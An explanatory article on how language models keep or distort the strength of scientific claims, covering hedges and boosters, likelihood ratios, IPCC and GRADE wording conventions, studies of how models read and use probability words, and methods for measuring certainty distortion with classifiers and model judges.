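# How strongly language models state scientific findings: hedges, overstatement and overqualification

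## Hedges, boosters and the strength of a scientific claim

Scientists rarely state a result flatly. They write that data "are consistent with" an idea, that a drug "may" help, or that a study "suggests" or "shows" something, and their colleagues read these words as signs of how firmly they stand behind the claim. Doctors, journalists and other scientists now get some findings through rewrites and summaries by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have begun to measure whether models preserve the strength of a claim when they reword it, and the results conflict. Some studies find that models make findings sound more certain or broader than the source did, while others find that recent models add doubts that aren't in the source. Researchers also disagree about whether the source's wording is the right standard, since published papers contain overstatements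 too. Following this research requires some vocabulary from linguistics and a little of the logic of evidence.

### What hedges and boosters do

A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "is consistent with". A booster raises that commitment, as "clearly", "proves" and "demonstrates" do. In *Disciplines and Discourses*, the applied linguist Ken Hyland searched 240 research articles from eight disciplines and found 14.5 hedges and 5.8 boosters per 1,000 words. Physicists hedged roughly half as often as philosophers (9.6 against 18.5 per 1,000 words) but also used fewer boosters (6.0 against 9.7), so a low count of hedges does not by itself mean that a field is confident.

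*Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) gives several reasons why authors hedge so much. One is accuracy. A biologist writes "X may cause Y" because "X causes Y" would overstate what is known. Another is self-protection. Researchers build reputations by making the strongest claim their evidence allows, and a hedge limits the damage if someone overturns that claim. Hedges are also a courtesy to readers, who ultimately decide whether a claim becomes accepted knowledge. Writing "we suggest that" instead of making a flat assertion leaves colleagues room to disagree.

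Hyland adds that it is often impossible to identify a single motive for a given hedge. An editor or a model that deletes "we suggest" may have removed a polite phrase, or the only sign that the sentence was a conjecture. Because the deleted words are the same in both cases, counting dropped hedges does not measure how many warnings were lost.

Hedging also varies by genre. Hyland compared research articles with university textbooks in three disciplines and found that hedges were almost three times as common in the articles. Textbook writers mostly arrange what their field already accepts, so they have less need to hedge. When someone rewrites a new claim in textbook prose, it therefore sounds more established than it is.

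Counting words from a list will also miss some changes in how strongly a writer commits to a claim. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) distinguishes boosters, which assert certainty, from factive verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. "The team realized that the drug works" contains no booster but treats it as settled that the drug works. The paper also distinguishes evidential markers, phrases such as "according to" that name the source of information and can strengthen or weaken a statement.

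### Certainty, scope and cause

Claim strength is how much a sentence asserts, and it has three parts. Expressed certainty is how sure the wording sounds. Scope is the range of people, settings and conditions the claim is said to cover. The third part is whether the sentence asserts a cause.

In an invented study, researchers follow 1,200 patients, some of whom take a certain drug, and the patients on the drug relapse less often than the others. The study is observational because the researchers recorded who took the drug but did not decide it. Here are some ways to report the finding.

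| Form | Sentence | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | In this study, patients on the drug relapsed less often. | A difference between two groups, with no cause |
| "Is consistent with" | The results are consistent with the drug having lowered relapse in these patients. | The results do not rule this cause out |
| "May" | The drug may have lowered relapse in these patients. | The cause is possible |
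| "Suggests" | The results suggest that the drug lowered relapse in these patients. | The results favour this cause, tentatively |
| "Indicates" | The results indicate that the drug lowered relapse in these patients. | The same, with less reserve |
| "Shows" | The results show that the drug lowered relapse in these patients. | The study has settled the matter |
| Causal | The drug lowered relapse in these patients. | The cause, as plain fact |
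| Generic | The drug lowers relapse. | The cause, as plain fact, for patients at large |

The order from "is consistent with" to "shows" is rough, and people asked to put numbers on such words do not agree exactly. But each comparison in the table changes only one part of the claim. Replacing "may" with "shows" raises the expressed certainty but keeps the same cause and patients. The causal form adds a cause to the observation, and both describe the same 1,200 people without hedging. The generic form widens the scope of the causal form. A generic is a statement about a whole category, with no "most" or "some" for a reader to check, and it includes patients older, younger or sicker than anyone in the study.

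A rewrite can also strengthen one part of a claim while weakening another. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) had raters judge causality, certainty and generality separately. They describe a human-written report on a paper that had found a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and dieting and unhealthy weight control in adolescents. The report changed fathers to parents, adolescents to kids, and the correlation to a cause of eating disorders. But it said only that such talk "could" have this effect, so it expressed less certainty than the paper. A checker that looked only for lost hedges would have rated the report as more cautious than the paper, which seems clearly wrong.

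### Wording, evidence and belief

People often conflate how strong a sentence sounds, how far the reported data justify it, and how confident its author is.

The wording of a claim is a poor guide to how strongly the writer believes it. By Hyland's definition, a hedge can express a lack of commitment or merely a wish not to express commitment categorically, and a reader cannot tell which. Boosters can also hide doubt. A sociologist whom Hyland interviewed described building a façade of authority in his writing: "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say."

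Natural scientists and engineers often leave themselves out of the sentence, writing "the data suggest" where a philosopher might write "I believe", even though the inference is still theirs. One physicist told Hyland that he does make decisions about his findings, but that tying those decisions closely to the results is more convincing.

A scientist can also be more confident in a claim than her study justifies. Suppose that a pharmacologist on the invented study has watched the drug work in animals for ten years and is 95% sure that it works in people. If she writes that the study "shows" an effect, she is sincere but still overstates the study, because her confidence comes mostly from the animal work. Overstatement here means making a claim stronger than the reported data and methods support, whether or not the writer believes it.

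In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, a study of how language models reword findings, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish expressed certainty from both truth and calibration. A model is calibrated when its stated or computed probabilities match how often it is right. In one of their examples, a text that reports evidence "to suggest that X may cause Y" is changed to conclude "X causes Y". The second version may be true, but it sounds more certain than the first.

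The strength of a sentence can be compared with its source, with the data, or with the author's confidence. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (Rudkin, 2026) offers a test for people revising academic papers, which is to ask "what exact evidence licences this wording?" Rudkin argues that a qualifier such as "may" or "is associated with" can define the claim, so an editor who removes it for brevity has changed the argument. His framework is conceptual, and he does not claim that it improves papers, but the question is useful because it leaves out the author's confidence. It can also give a different answer from a comparison with the source. If the invented study used "shows" and a summary uses "suggests", the summary has departed from its source but moved closer to the evidence.

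### Why "consistent with" commits a writer to so little

Data are consistent with an explanation when the explanation does not rule them out, so a writer who calls them consistent is claiming very little. If patients on a drug have fewer relapses, the drug may be working. But doctors may have prescribed it to healthier patients, patients who are careful to take their medicine may also look after themselves better, or the difference may be luck. The writer can truthfully say that the results are consistent with any of these explanations.

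The same phrase comes up in court. The Northern Ireland Court of Appeal (2012) recorded that a forensic expert was asked whether her findings were "consistent with" a pair of trainers having carried a dead person's blood onto a board. She said that she might expect such findings if the blood had been wet, but stressed that this was only one of the possibilities. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for experts in England and Wales, classes starting from the observations and looking for explanations that fit them as investigative work. This work does not show how strongly the findings support any explanation. To measure that, the expert has to assess how much more probable the observations would be under one proposition than under a competing one.

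The quotient of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. For the invented study:

likelihood ratio = P(data, if the drug lowers relapse) ÷ P(data, if it does not)

Turning the likelihood ratio into a probability also requires a prior, which is the probability given to the hypothesis before seeing the data. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing the data equal the odds before multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With a prior of 0.5, the starting odds are 1 to 1, so the new probability is the ratio divided by one plus the ratio.

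Suppose there was a 0.8 chance of seeing such a gap in relapses if the drug works, and a 0.7 chance if it does not, because doctors tended to give it to healthier patients. The ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, which raises the probability that the drug works from 0.50 to only 0.53, even though the data fit the hypothesis very well. A ratio of 4 would raise it to 0.80, and a ratio of 100 to 0.99. No convention ties particular verbs to these ratios, and authors do not compute a ratio before choosing a verb, but as an illustration, "consistent with" could correspond to 0.53, "suggests" to 0.80 and "shows" to 0.99.

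"Proves" belongs at the strongest end of the scale. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’*, point out that a forensic examiner who asserts a conclusion with categorical certainty relies on the judgement that the observations could not have arisen under any alternative. That judgement makes the denominator in the formula zero, so the ratio has no upper limit. An observational study of 1,200 patients comes nowhere near ruling out every alternative.

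The probability that a claim is true depends on its prior probability as well as the likelihood ratio. If the drug had only a 0.1 chance of working before the evidence came in, a ratio of 4 would raise that to about 0.31, and the drug would probably still be useless. This is why the Forensic Science Regulator wants experts to state that support for a proposition does not necessarily make it more likely to be true than its rival.

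A likelihood ratio can also mislead when the rival hypothesis is poorly chosen. Fenton, Jamieson and colleagues (2020), writing about DNA evidence, warn that even a high ratio may not support a hypothesis if the alternative it is compared with is not its negation. The same problem is common in medical research, because a test of statistical significance addresses only chance. Suppose patients who took a drug did better than those who didn't, and exactly one of three explanations is right: the drug works (prior 0.2), the gap is luck (0.2), or doctors chose healthier patients for the drug (0.6). Let the probability of seeing the gap under each explanation be 0.6, 0.03 and 0.9 respectively. Compared with luck, the drug hypothesis has a ratio of 20. But when all three explanations are considered, the probability that the drug works falls from 0.20 to 0.18, because the doctors' choices explain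 the data even better. An author who relied on the ratio of 20 to write that the study "shows" the drug works would have badly overstated the finding.

### What each error costs

Readers may act on a claim that is stated too strongly. Belem and colleagues give a real example from radiology. A report gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone. A language model's paraphrase dropped the hedge and attributed the space to the disease. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the lungs too early. Wührl and colleagues write that distorted reporting can also harm the wider public, by leading people to change their behaviour in unhealthy ways and to lose trust in scientific institutions.

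People forgive excess caution more easily than overstatement, which I suspect is why they notice it less. *Do not hedge to excess*, a page in the Universitat de Barcelona's style guide, gives an example sentence about Japanese and Western rhetoric that uses "seems", "suggest", "may" and "possibly" to qualify a single idea. It comments that an argument hedged this much is probably not worth making. The corrected version keeps only "suggests" and one "some". The guide also warns against overstating the point by writing that the evidence "proves" it. But the corrected sentence still makes a stronger claim than the original, and whether that is an improvement depends on evidence about rhetoric that a style guide cannot supply.

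Needless doubt does the most harm when it applies to the observation itself. The Forensic Science Regulator distinguishes "I found none of the material", which is a fact about what the examiner did, from "None of the material was present", which may not be true. The same distinction applies to the invented study. The researchers counted fewer relapses among patients on the drug, but the reason for the difference is uncertain. A summary that says "patients on the drug may have relapsed less often" casts doubt on the count without any basis in the study. Readers can then no longer tell that the researchers found a difference, even though the hedge can look like scientific modesty.

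## How language models read and use hedges

A model that rewrites a scientific claim has to interpret the source's hedge and then choose its own words, and it can make a mistake at either step. It might take "possible" to mean something much stronger than people do. Or it might interpret the word as people do but use it in its own answers regardless of its confidence. Psychologists have asked people to put numbers on words like "possible" since the 1960s, and computer scientists now give language models the same task.

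### How people read hedges

In the standard experiment, participants read a hedged statement and rate how likely it is from 0 to 100. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, ran it with 94 people in the United States and ten language models. A typical statement was "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", and participants rated how likely Sonia thinks rain is. To keep participants' own beliefs from affecting their answers, the researchers used statements that nobody could check, such as that a stranger's boss has two pets. They tested 14 expressions such as "unlikely", and each person rated each expression twice.

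As a group, people put the expressions in the expected order, from "very unlikely" up to "almost certain", but individuals often gave different numbers for the same expression. Participants answered in steps of five, and two participants gave the same number about 18% of the time. Always choosing the most common number for each expression would have matched a randomly chosen answer only 28% of the time. One person's average for an expression typically differed from the group's by 9 points.

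The meaning of "possible" is especially variable. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models put uncertainty into words, reports that people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also assign a higher probability to the same word when the event is common. Severe consequences have the same effect, even when the events compared are equally frequent, so a "possible" stroke may sound likelier than a "possible" rash.

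Tables of averages don't show this disagreement. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) ties hedges to probabilities using a meta-analysis that gives a mean and a 95% confidence interval for each of 35 expressions. But the interval shows how precisely researchers know the mean, so it shrinks as more people take part, even if they disagree as much as before.

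### Whether models read them the same way

Most of the models in the 2024 experiment ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. Seven of the ten agreed with the crowd more often than individual people did, with Google's Gemini at 25% and GPT-4 at 24%. Two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, scored 11% and 8% and got the order wrong. The comparison with individuals favors the models, because anything that returns the typical answer every time will beat most people on this measure, and the models' answers varied much less than the human ones. The models had learned the average reading, which still differs from that of a reader who takes "possible" to mean 20%.

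Newer models behave similarly. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign numbers to eleven expressions of probability, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost exactly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give higher numbers than people for the expressions in between. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37.

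The models also treated opposites more symmetrically than people did. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. Some of these differences may arise because the human figures are decades old or because the prompt used one fixed wording.

Petridis and colleagues conclude that a patient who reads "side effects are unlikely" in a model's answer may infer a lower probability than the model's own estimate. That follows only if models use the word for the same probability when writing as when reading. The researchers tested part of this by giving a model a number, asking for a word that fits it, and then asking in a separate query what number the word stands for. The final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25 points, and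 four of the smaller models did worse than that. The large models were therefore fairly consistent between writing and reading these words, but the experimenters supplied the initial number, which doesn't happen when a model answers an ordinary question.

Whole sentences are also harder for models to interpret than hedging words alone. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had four models write answers to trivia questions at five levels of confidence, then paid crowd workers to rate how confident 10,000 of the sentences sounded. When models rated the same kind of sentence, the typical error against the human average (the square root of the reported mean squared error) was about 13.5 points for GPT-5 and about 19 for GPT-4o mini. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on other ratings from the same crowd had an error of about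 7.

These errors are hard to interpret because Tao and colleagues filtered the human ratings heavily. Each sentence had five ratings. The researchers discarded any rating more than one standard deviation from the average that reliable workers had set for its confidence level, then kept only sentences with at least three ratings left. The first step left 12,762 of 50,000 ratings, and the second left only 1,622 of 10,000 sentences. The test set therefore consists of sentences on which people more or less agreed. The researchers say that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple", a 40-point range that makes an error of 13.5 points look small.

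### When a model's own beliefs get in the way

In the 2024 experiment, models' prior knowledge appeared to affect how they interpreted hedges, which is the most worrying result for anyone who wants models to summarise research. The researchers repeated the task with 60 easy trivia statements, some true and some false. Models still had to judge how likely the speaker thought each statement was, so its truth should have made no difference. But the six best models gave numbers 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible" the gap reached 49.5 points. People's answers also shifted, but much less. On another 400 statements from school science questions, every model except Gemma 2B showed a gap of about 6 to 17 points.

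Belem and colleagues also give an example from June 2024, when they asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two short passages, each saying that scientists believed something to be "probable". For the passage on human activity as the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" this from a "comprehensive" study. For the passage on early vaccination and autism, it used "suggests" and "possible link".

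The second headline may well do less harm than a faithful one, since the claim about vaccines is false, but it still misreports what the scientists in the passage believed. A model that adjusts hedges in this way would state findings more strongly when they fit what it learned in training and more weakly when they don't. This is a bad trait in a model that summarises new research, because people often want to hear about the surprising findings. The headlines are a single pair from a model that is now old. Petridis and colleagues tested newer models, but showed them only words by themselves, without a statement that could be true or false, so their good results don't show whether the problem remains.

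### Conventions that fix the meaning

Some fields define what their hedges mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, assigns a probability to each of its likelihood terms. *Some comments on the possible causes of climate change* (2008) reprints the likelihood scale the panel was using at the time. The panel has a separate scale of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", which reflects the quality and quantity of the evidence and how far experts agree.

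In medicine, many systematic reviews and guidelines use GRADE, a system that rates how certain a body of evidence is and links each rating to wording. Writers state that a treatment "reduces" relapses when certainty is high, "probably reduces" them when it is moderate, and "may reduce" them when it is low. Radiologists' wording follows custom more than rules. "Consistent with" logically commits a writer to very little, but in a radiology report it can introduce a diagnosis that the radiologist considers nearly firm.

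| Where | Wording | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, likelihood | "virtually certain" | Probability above 99% |
| | "very likely" | Above 90% |
| | "likely" | Above 66% |
| | "more likely than not" | Above 50% |
| | "unlikely" | Below 33% |
| | "very unlikely" | Below 10% |
| IPCC, confidence | "high confidence" | Strong evidence and agreement among experts |
| GRADE | "probably reduces" | Moderate certainty of evidence |
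| | "may reduce" | Low certainty of evidence |
| Radiology, by custom | "consistent with" | Often a nearly firm diagnosis |

Under these conventions, a small edit can greatly change the meaning. A model that drops "probably" from a GRADE statement presents moderate-certainty evidence as high-certainty. Replacing "probably" with "may" lowers the stated certainty, though a reader who doesn't know the system might see no difference. Changing "consistent with pneumonia" to "could be pneumonia" might preserve the meaning in a research paper but badly weaken it in a radiology report.

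Reading a word as the average person does can also be the wrong goal for a model. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human readings of 115 expressions from earlier psychological studies. On average, people put "very likely" at about 85%, which is below the IPCC's minimum for the phrase, and "likely" at 65.5%, just under the IPCC's minimum. A model that reads an IPCC report as most people would will therefore take these phrases to mean lower probabilities than the IPCC intends.

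Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether models can choose the right word for a known probability. They gave nine models lists of 100 estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, presented as another program's predictions of the risk of a flood or a cancer. Each model had to describe the likelihood with one of seven IPCC-style terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The calibration score, from 0 to 1, was high when a model used stronger words for higher probabilities and fell when it left some of the terms unused.

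GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and always gave the same word for the same input. Its choices differed from published probability ranges for the terms, including the IPCC's, by an average of 0.08. The other models, most of them small, had errors of 0.24 to 0.41 and tended to overstate the likelihood. So at least one recent large model can apply the convention when it is given the numbers.

The same models did poorly when they had to describe how precise the prediction was, on a scale from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and none of the others did better. Whatever the data, the models mostly chose phrases near the middle of the scale, such as "somewhat certain". Stating the precision in the prompt did not help, so the researchers attribute the low scores to the models' choice of words rather than their arithmetic.

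That verdict seems too harsh. No convention ties phrases like "somewhat certain" to a degree of precision, and the experiment had no human participants to show what people would choose. The predictions also differed less in precision than the seven phrases suggest. For probabilities near one half, the least precise had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points and the most precise about 1.6. A sensible person might describe them all with one phrase and lose points for it. When the researchers instead scored precision by the variance of the prediction, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

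Other tests use the IPCC's labels to measure how accurately models can judge the confidence level that experts assigned to a sentence. *ClimateX* (2023) collected sentences and their confidence levels from the panel's sixth assessment report, and *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) used the same data. The model has to estimate how much evidence supports each sentence, so it can do well because it knows a lot about climate science, or do badly even if it understands "medium confidence" perfectly. The test measures calibration on climate questions and gives little evidence of how models would treat the label in a text they were summarising.

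### Whether hedges track a model's own confidence

When a model answers a question in its own words, no one gives it a probability to express. Its hedges are useful if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Tao and colleagues measured this by pairing right and wrong answers from the same model and counting how often the right one sounded more confident. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence.

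On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 scored 0.50 when the researchers asked only the question, which means its wording carried no information about whether it was right. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.62. When the researchers told the models to hedge if uncertain, Claude Sonnet 4 rose to 0.82 but GPT-5 only to 0.53. Tao and colleagues take the improvements to mean that models have some information about their own uncertainty but need an instruction to put it into words, an explanation that fits Claude Sonnet 4 much better than GPT-5.

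Duan and colleagues used their table of human readings to score hedges in answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The hedges predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the score was 0.41, worse than chance, because the more confident-sounding answers were more often wrong.

The researchers then calculated which probabilities for GPT-4o's hedges best predicted whether its answers were correct. On a set of science questions, "almost certain" came out at 0.68 and "very likely" at 0.36, compared with 0.92 and 0.85 for people. The paper's title is based on these values, but it overstates what the experiment supports. The values describe how often GPT-4o tended to be right when it used a phrase on those questions, after some smoothing between similar phrases, rather than what the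 model means by the phrase. "Likely" came out at 0.00, for example, and it is hard to believe that GPT-4o uses "likely" to mean "impossible". A few wrong answers in a small training sample are a more plausible explanation.

A model can also be confident and wrong, in which case an unhedged answer accurately expresses its confidence but still misleads the reader. A model might also use hedges consistently but in an unusual way. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was nearly sure, most people would misunderstand it, but anyone who had learned the pattern could infer that it was nearly sure.

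Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such a code in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, across 11 sets of questions. Their method goes as follows:

1. The model answers a question, using at most one hedge per sentence and only when uncertain.
2. The researchers put the same question to the model again several times, and another model checks how many of the new answers contradict the original sentence.
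3. The model's confidence in the sentence is 1 minus the share of new answers that contradict it. If 2 out of 10 do, the confidence is 0.8.
4. The average confidence over all sentences with "perhaps" is the value of "perhaps" for that model on that set of questions. Sentences with no hedge get a value too.

If a model uses hedges consistently, the confidence value of a hedge on one set of questions should predict the model's confidence when it uses that hedge elsewhere. These predictions were fairly accurate within a single subject, with average errors between 0.08 and 0.16. When the researchers applied the values to a different set of questions, the errors rose for every model, to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a user who learned how much confidence its "probably" indicates in one subject could not rely on that in another. The values also tended to be higher on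 sets of questions that the model answered more accurately, so the same word went with more confidence on easy questions than on hard ones.

The two Gemini 3 models had some of the smallest errors across subjects. But their hedges all had nearly the same value, with a standard deviation of only 8% of the mean, which makes it easier to keep each hedge's meaning stable. The other models' hedges were further apart but still clustered in a narrow band, even though the models' confidence in individual answers ranged from near 0 to near 1.

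The ranking of the hedges seemed more consistent. For most models, the rankings on two different sets of questions had a correlation of at least 0.68, where 1 means identical rankings. Much of this came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, kept its ranking. For most of the others, a reader can learn something from whether the model hedged, but probably not much from whether it wrote "likely" or "possibly".

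When Liu and Cohan prompted four models by telling them that they had good access to their own uncertainty, the values of the hedges moved even closer together.

One weakness of their measure of confidence is that it counts a model that repeats the same mistake every time as fully confident. The tasks were also question answering, where a hedge expresses doubt about the model's own answer. In a summary, the paper's hedges express the scientists' doubt, so the model should keep them however confident it is. Bad results on these tasks do not prove that models summarise badly, but they do mean that if a model adds its own hedge to a summary, the word it picks is weak evidence of how doubtful the claim is.

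### "Likely" and "suggests"

These experiments mostly concern probability words such as "likely" and "possible", or phrases such as "I think". Scientific papers also rely on evidential verbs such as "suggests", "indicates" and "shows". "Suggests" describes how far a particular piece of evidence supports a claim, whereas "likely" describes how probable the claim is, given everything the writer knows.

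A study can support a claim that is still probably false. The drug that started with a 0.1 chance of working still had only a 0.31 chance after a study with a likelihood ratio of 4. A scientist could reasonably write that the study "suggests" the drug works, even though the IPCC's scale would call it "unlikely" that the drug works. If an experimenter showed people the sentence "The study suggests that the drug works" and asked how likely the drug is to work, their answers would reflect both the meaning of "suggests" and their prior opinion of the drug.

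For this reason, a model that scores well on "likely" and "unlikely" may not score well on "suggests" and "shows". Some of Tao and colleagues' sentences contain phrases close to evidential verbs, such as "it seems" and "he appears to have been", but these qualify answers to trivia questions, not inferences from data.

An experiment on evidential verbs could start with invented findings, to keep prior opinions from affecting the answers of people or models. Each finding would appear with "is consistent with", "suggests", "indicates", "shows" and "proves". Some participants would rate how probable the claim is, and others how strongly the study supports it over the alternatives. The participants should include general readers and scientists from several fields, such as radiologists, who use "consistent with" in a special way. The researchers would need to publish the full distribution of answers,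 because averages would hide disagreement. Models would then rate the same sentences, along with some real findings to which they assign a high or low probability, to test whether the bias from the 2024 experiment also affects how they interpret verbs.

A second part would test which words people and models choose when the strength of the evidence is known exactly. For example, one urn could hold 80% red balls and another 20%, and someone could draw from one of them without saying which. A single red ball is four times as probable from the first urn as from the second. Three red balls in a row, with each ball returned before the next draw, are 64 times as probable. People and models could read a description of the draws and choose a verb for the conclusion that the balls came from the first urn. If models wrote "shows" after one ball and scientists did so only after three, the models would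 be overstating the evidence.

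## How escalation is measured, and against which human baseline

Escalation is a change of wording that makes a claim stronger than it was in the source, or stronger than the evidence supports. Softening makes a claim weaker or narrower than it was in the source. Most measures in this section compare a rewrite with its source, so "escalation" here means strengthening a claim beyond its source. Researchers first counted hedges, then trained classifiers, and now mostly ask a language model to compare the two texts. Two methods can give very different figures for much the same sentences.

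### Counting hedges

The simplest method is to count the hedges in the source and in the rewrite, which requires a list of hedging words. Chen, Song and Heo (2017), in *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words*, started with a short list based on a thesaurus, used a program to find words with similar meanings in scientific papers, and had two judges accept or reject the candidates. A longer list catches more phrasings, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it still misses doubt that writers convey through grammar and style.

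Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, tested how much hedge counts miss. They trained annotators to rate the certainty of findings from abstracts and news stories on a six-point scale. The number of hedges had a correlation of 0.55 with these ratings, so it explained about 30% of the variation. The sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", for example, expresses doubt but contains no listed hedge. When they predicted the ratings of new findings from hedge words alone, the correlation with the actual ratings was −0.02, largely because few findings in an ordinary sample contain a hedge.

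### Training a classifier

A classifier learns from examples that people have rated. Pei and Jurgens used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, and its scores had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings on findings it had not seen, or 0.57 on a random sample. They also trained classifiers for six aspects of a finding that can be uncertain, such as its numbers and how the authors frame it. Other researchers worked on causal language, including Bei Yu and colleagues, who classified the causal wording of research conclusions in 2019.

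These classifiers score one sentence at a time, so a researcher who wants to detect escalation has to score the source and the rewrite separately and subtract one score from the other. Belem and colleagues tested this method on 400 findings, which two large models had edited slightly to raise or lower the expressed certainty. They also retrained a classifier on the ratings that Wührl and colleagues had collected. The retrained classifier chose the correct one of three certainty levels for 61% of test sentences, compared with 42% for always choosing the most common level.

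The classifier detected most of the softening but hardly any of the escalation. Its scores ran from −1 to 1, and the median change was −1.03 when the edit lowered certainty but only 0.04 when the edit raised it. One of Pei and Jurgens's classifiers shows why. It gave a certainty score of 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested the importance" of liver disease in another illness. The score could hardly go higher, and it rose only to 0.999 when the edit changed the wording to "strongly support the importance". A study that relied on such a classifier could conclude that rewriting mostly weakens claims only because the classifier missed the cases where rewriting strengthened them.

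Asking a language model for a score from 0 to 1 had a similar problem, because GPT-5.4 nano often gave the original and the edited sentence the same score. Belem and colleagues concluded that the model needs both texts at once.

### Comparing two texts directly

Their measure starts from the certainty difference:

certainty difference = c(rewrite) − c(source)

Here c is the expressed certainty of a text, from 0 to 1. A positive difference means that the rewrite sounds more certain than the source. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites with a nonzero difference. It is the sum of an upward part, the share that sound more certain, and a downward part, the share that sound less certain.

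No one can observe c directly, so the researchers estimate the difference with a model judge, which is a language model that rates or compares texts in place of people. The procedure is as follows:

1. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, receives the source and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", with no indication of which is which.
2. It reasons about the wording of both texts and chooses one of five answers about which sounds more certain: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B.
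3. The researchers ask again with the texts in the opposite order, because models sometimes favour a text for its position.
4. If both answers favour the same text but differ in strength, the weaker answer counts. If they favour different texts, the pair counts as a tie.
5. The result becomes a number from −2, when the source is clearly more certain, to 2, when the rewrite is.

For scientific findings, swapping the order produced conflicting answers in 7% to 18% of pairs, depending on the task and on which model wrote the text. When a stronger model reviewed these conflicts, it rated half of them as ties and could not settle another third. Counting them all as ties therefore seems reasonable, though it probably hides a few real changes.

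Suppose a model rewrites 100 findings, and 27 of the rewrites sound more certain than the source, 19 sound less certain and 54 sound the same. The certainty distortion is (27 + 19)/100 = 46%. The ratio of increases to decreases is 27/19, or about 1.4.

Now suppose that 23 of 100 rewrites go up and 23 go down. The ratio is 1, so the model has no bias on average, but 46% of the rewrites still misstate how certain the source was. An opposite mistake in another rewrite doesn't help someone who reads only one. Belem and colleagues saw this with real models, in a test where the ratio was 1.0 and the distortion was about 40%. Distortion can also be low when the bias is strong. If 3 rewrites in 100 go up and 1 goes down, the ratio is 3, but 96% of the rewrites are faithful.

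The measured distortion rate also depends heavily on whether "slightly" counts as a change. For findings rewritten as news, the rate ranged across five models from 44% to 75% when "slightly" answers counted, and from 4% to 16% when only "clearly" answers did. Both ranges are legitimate, but "up to 75% of rewrites are distorted" makes most of the changes sound much worse than they are.

The judge compares two texts and picks the one that communicates its main finding more confidently. A rewrite that extends a finding from elderly patients to everyone could therefore score zero, because it broadens the claim without expressing more certainty. Whole documents are harder to compare because the judge must first match sentences that make the same claim. Belem and colleagues checked their method for medical reports on 160 specially constructed pairs but have not yet validated the document-level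 measure against human ratings.

### How well the judge matches people

To validate the judge on single sentences, the researchers recruited 138 people in the United States with at least an undergraduate degree. They excluded nine for poor-quality responses, leaving 129. Each person compared 20 of 240 pairs on the same five-point scale, so each pair received about 11 ratings on average.

The raters did not agree much. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was about 0.25, even though recruits first had to give the majority answer on at least four of five practice examples.

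The researchers then calculated how well each person's ratings matched the average of everyone else's. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation that measures how consistently two sets of ratings put pairs of items in the same order. The average person scored 0.34 and the judge scored 0.47, which was about 0.16 higher than the retrained classifier.

With agreement this low, one person's verdict on one pair is worth very little. But averaging helps. If the reliability of a single rating is r, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychometrics gives the reliability of the average of k ratings:

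reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Taking alpha as a rough value for r, the average of 11 ratings has a reliability of 2.75/3.5, or about 0.79, so it can be a decent standard even though individual raters disagree. This assumes that their errors are independent. If most people mistake technical vocabulary for confidence, adding raters will not remove the error, and a judge that makes the same mistake will look accurate.

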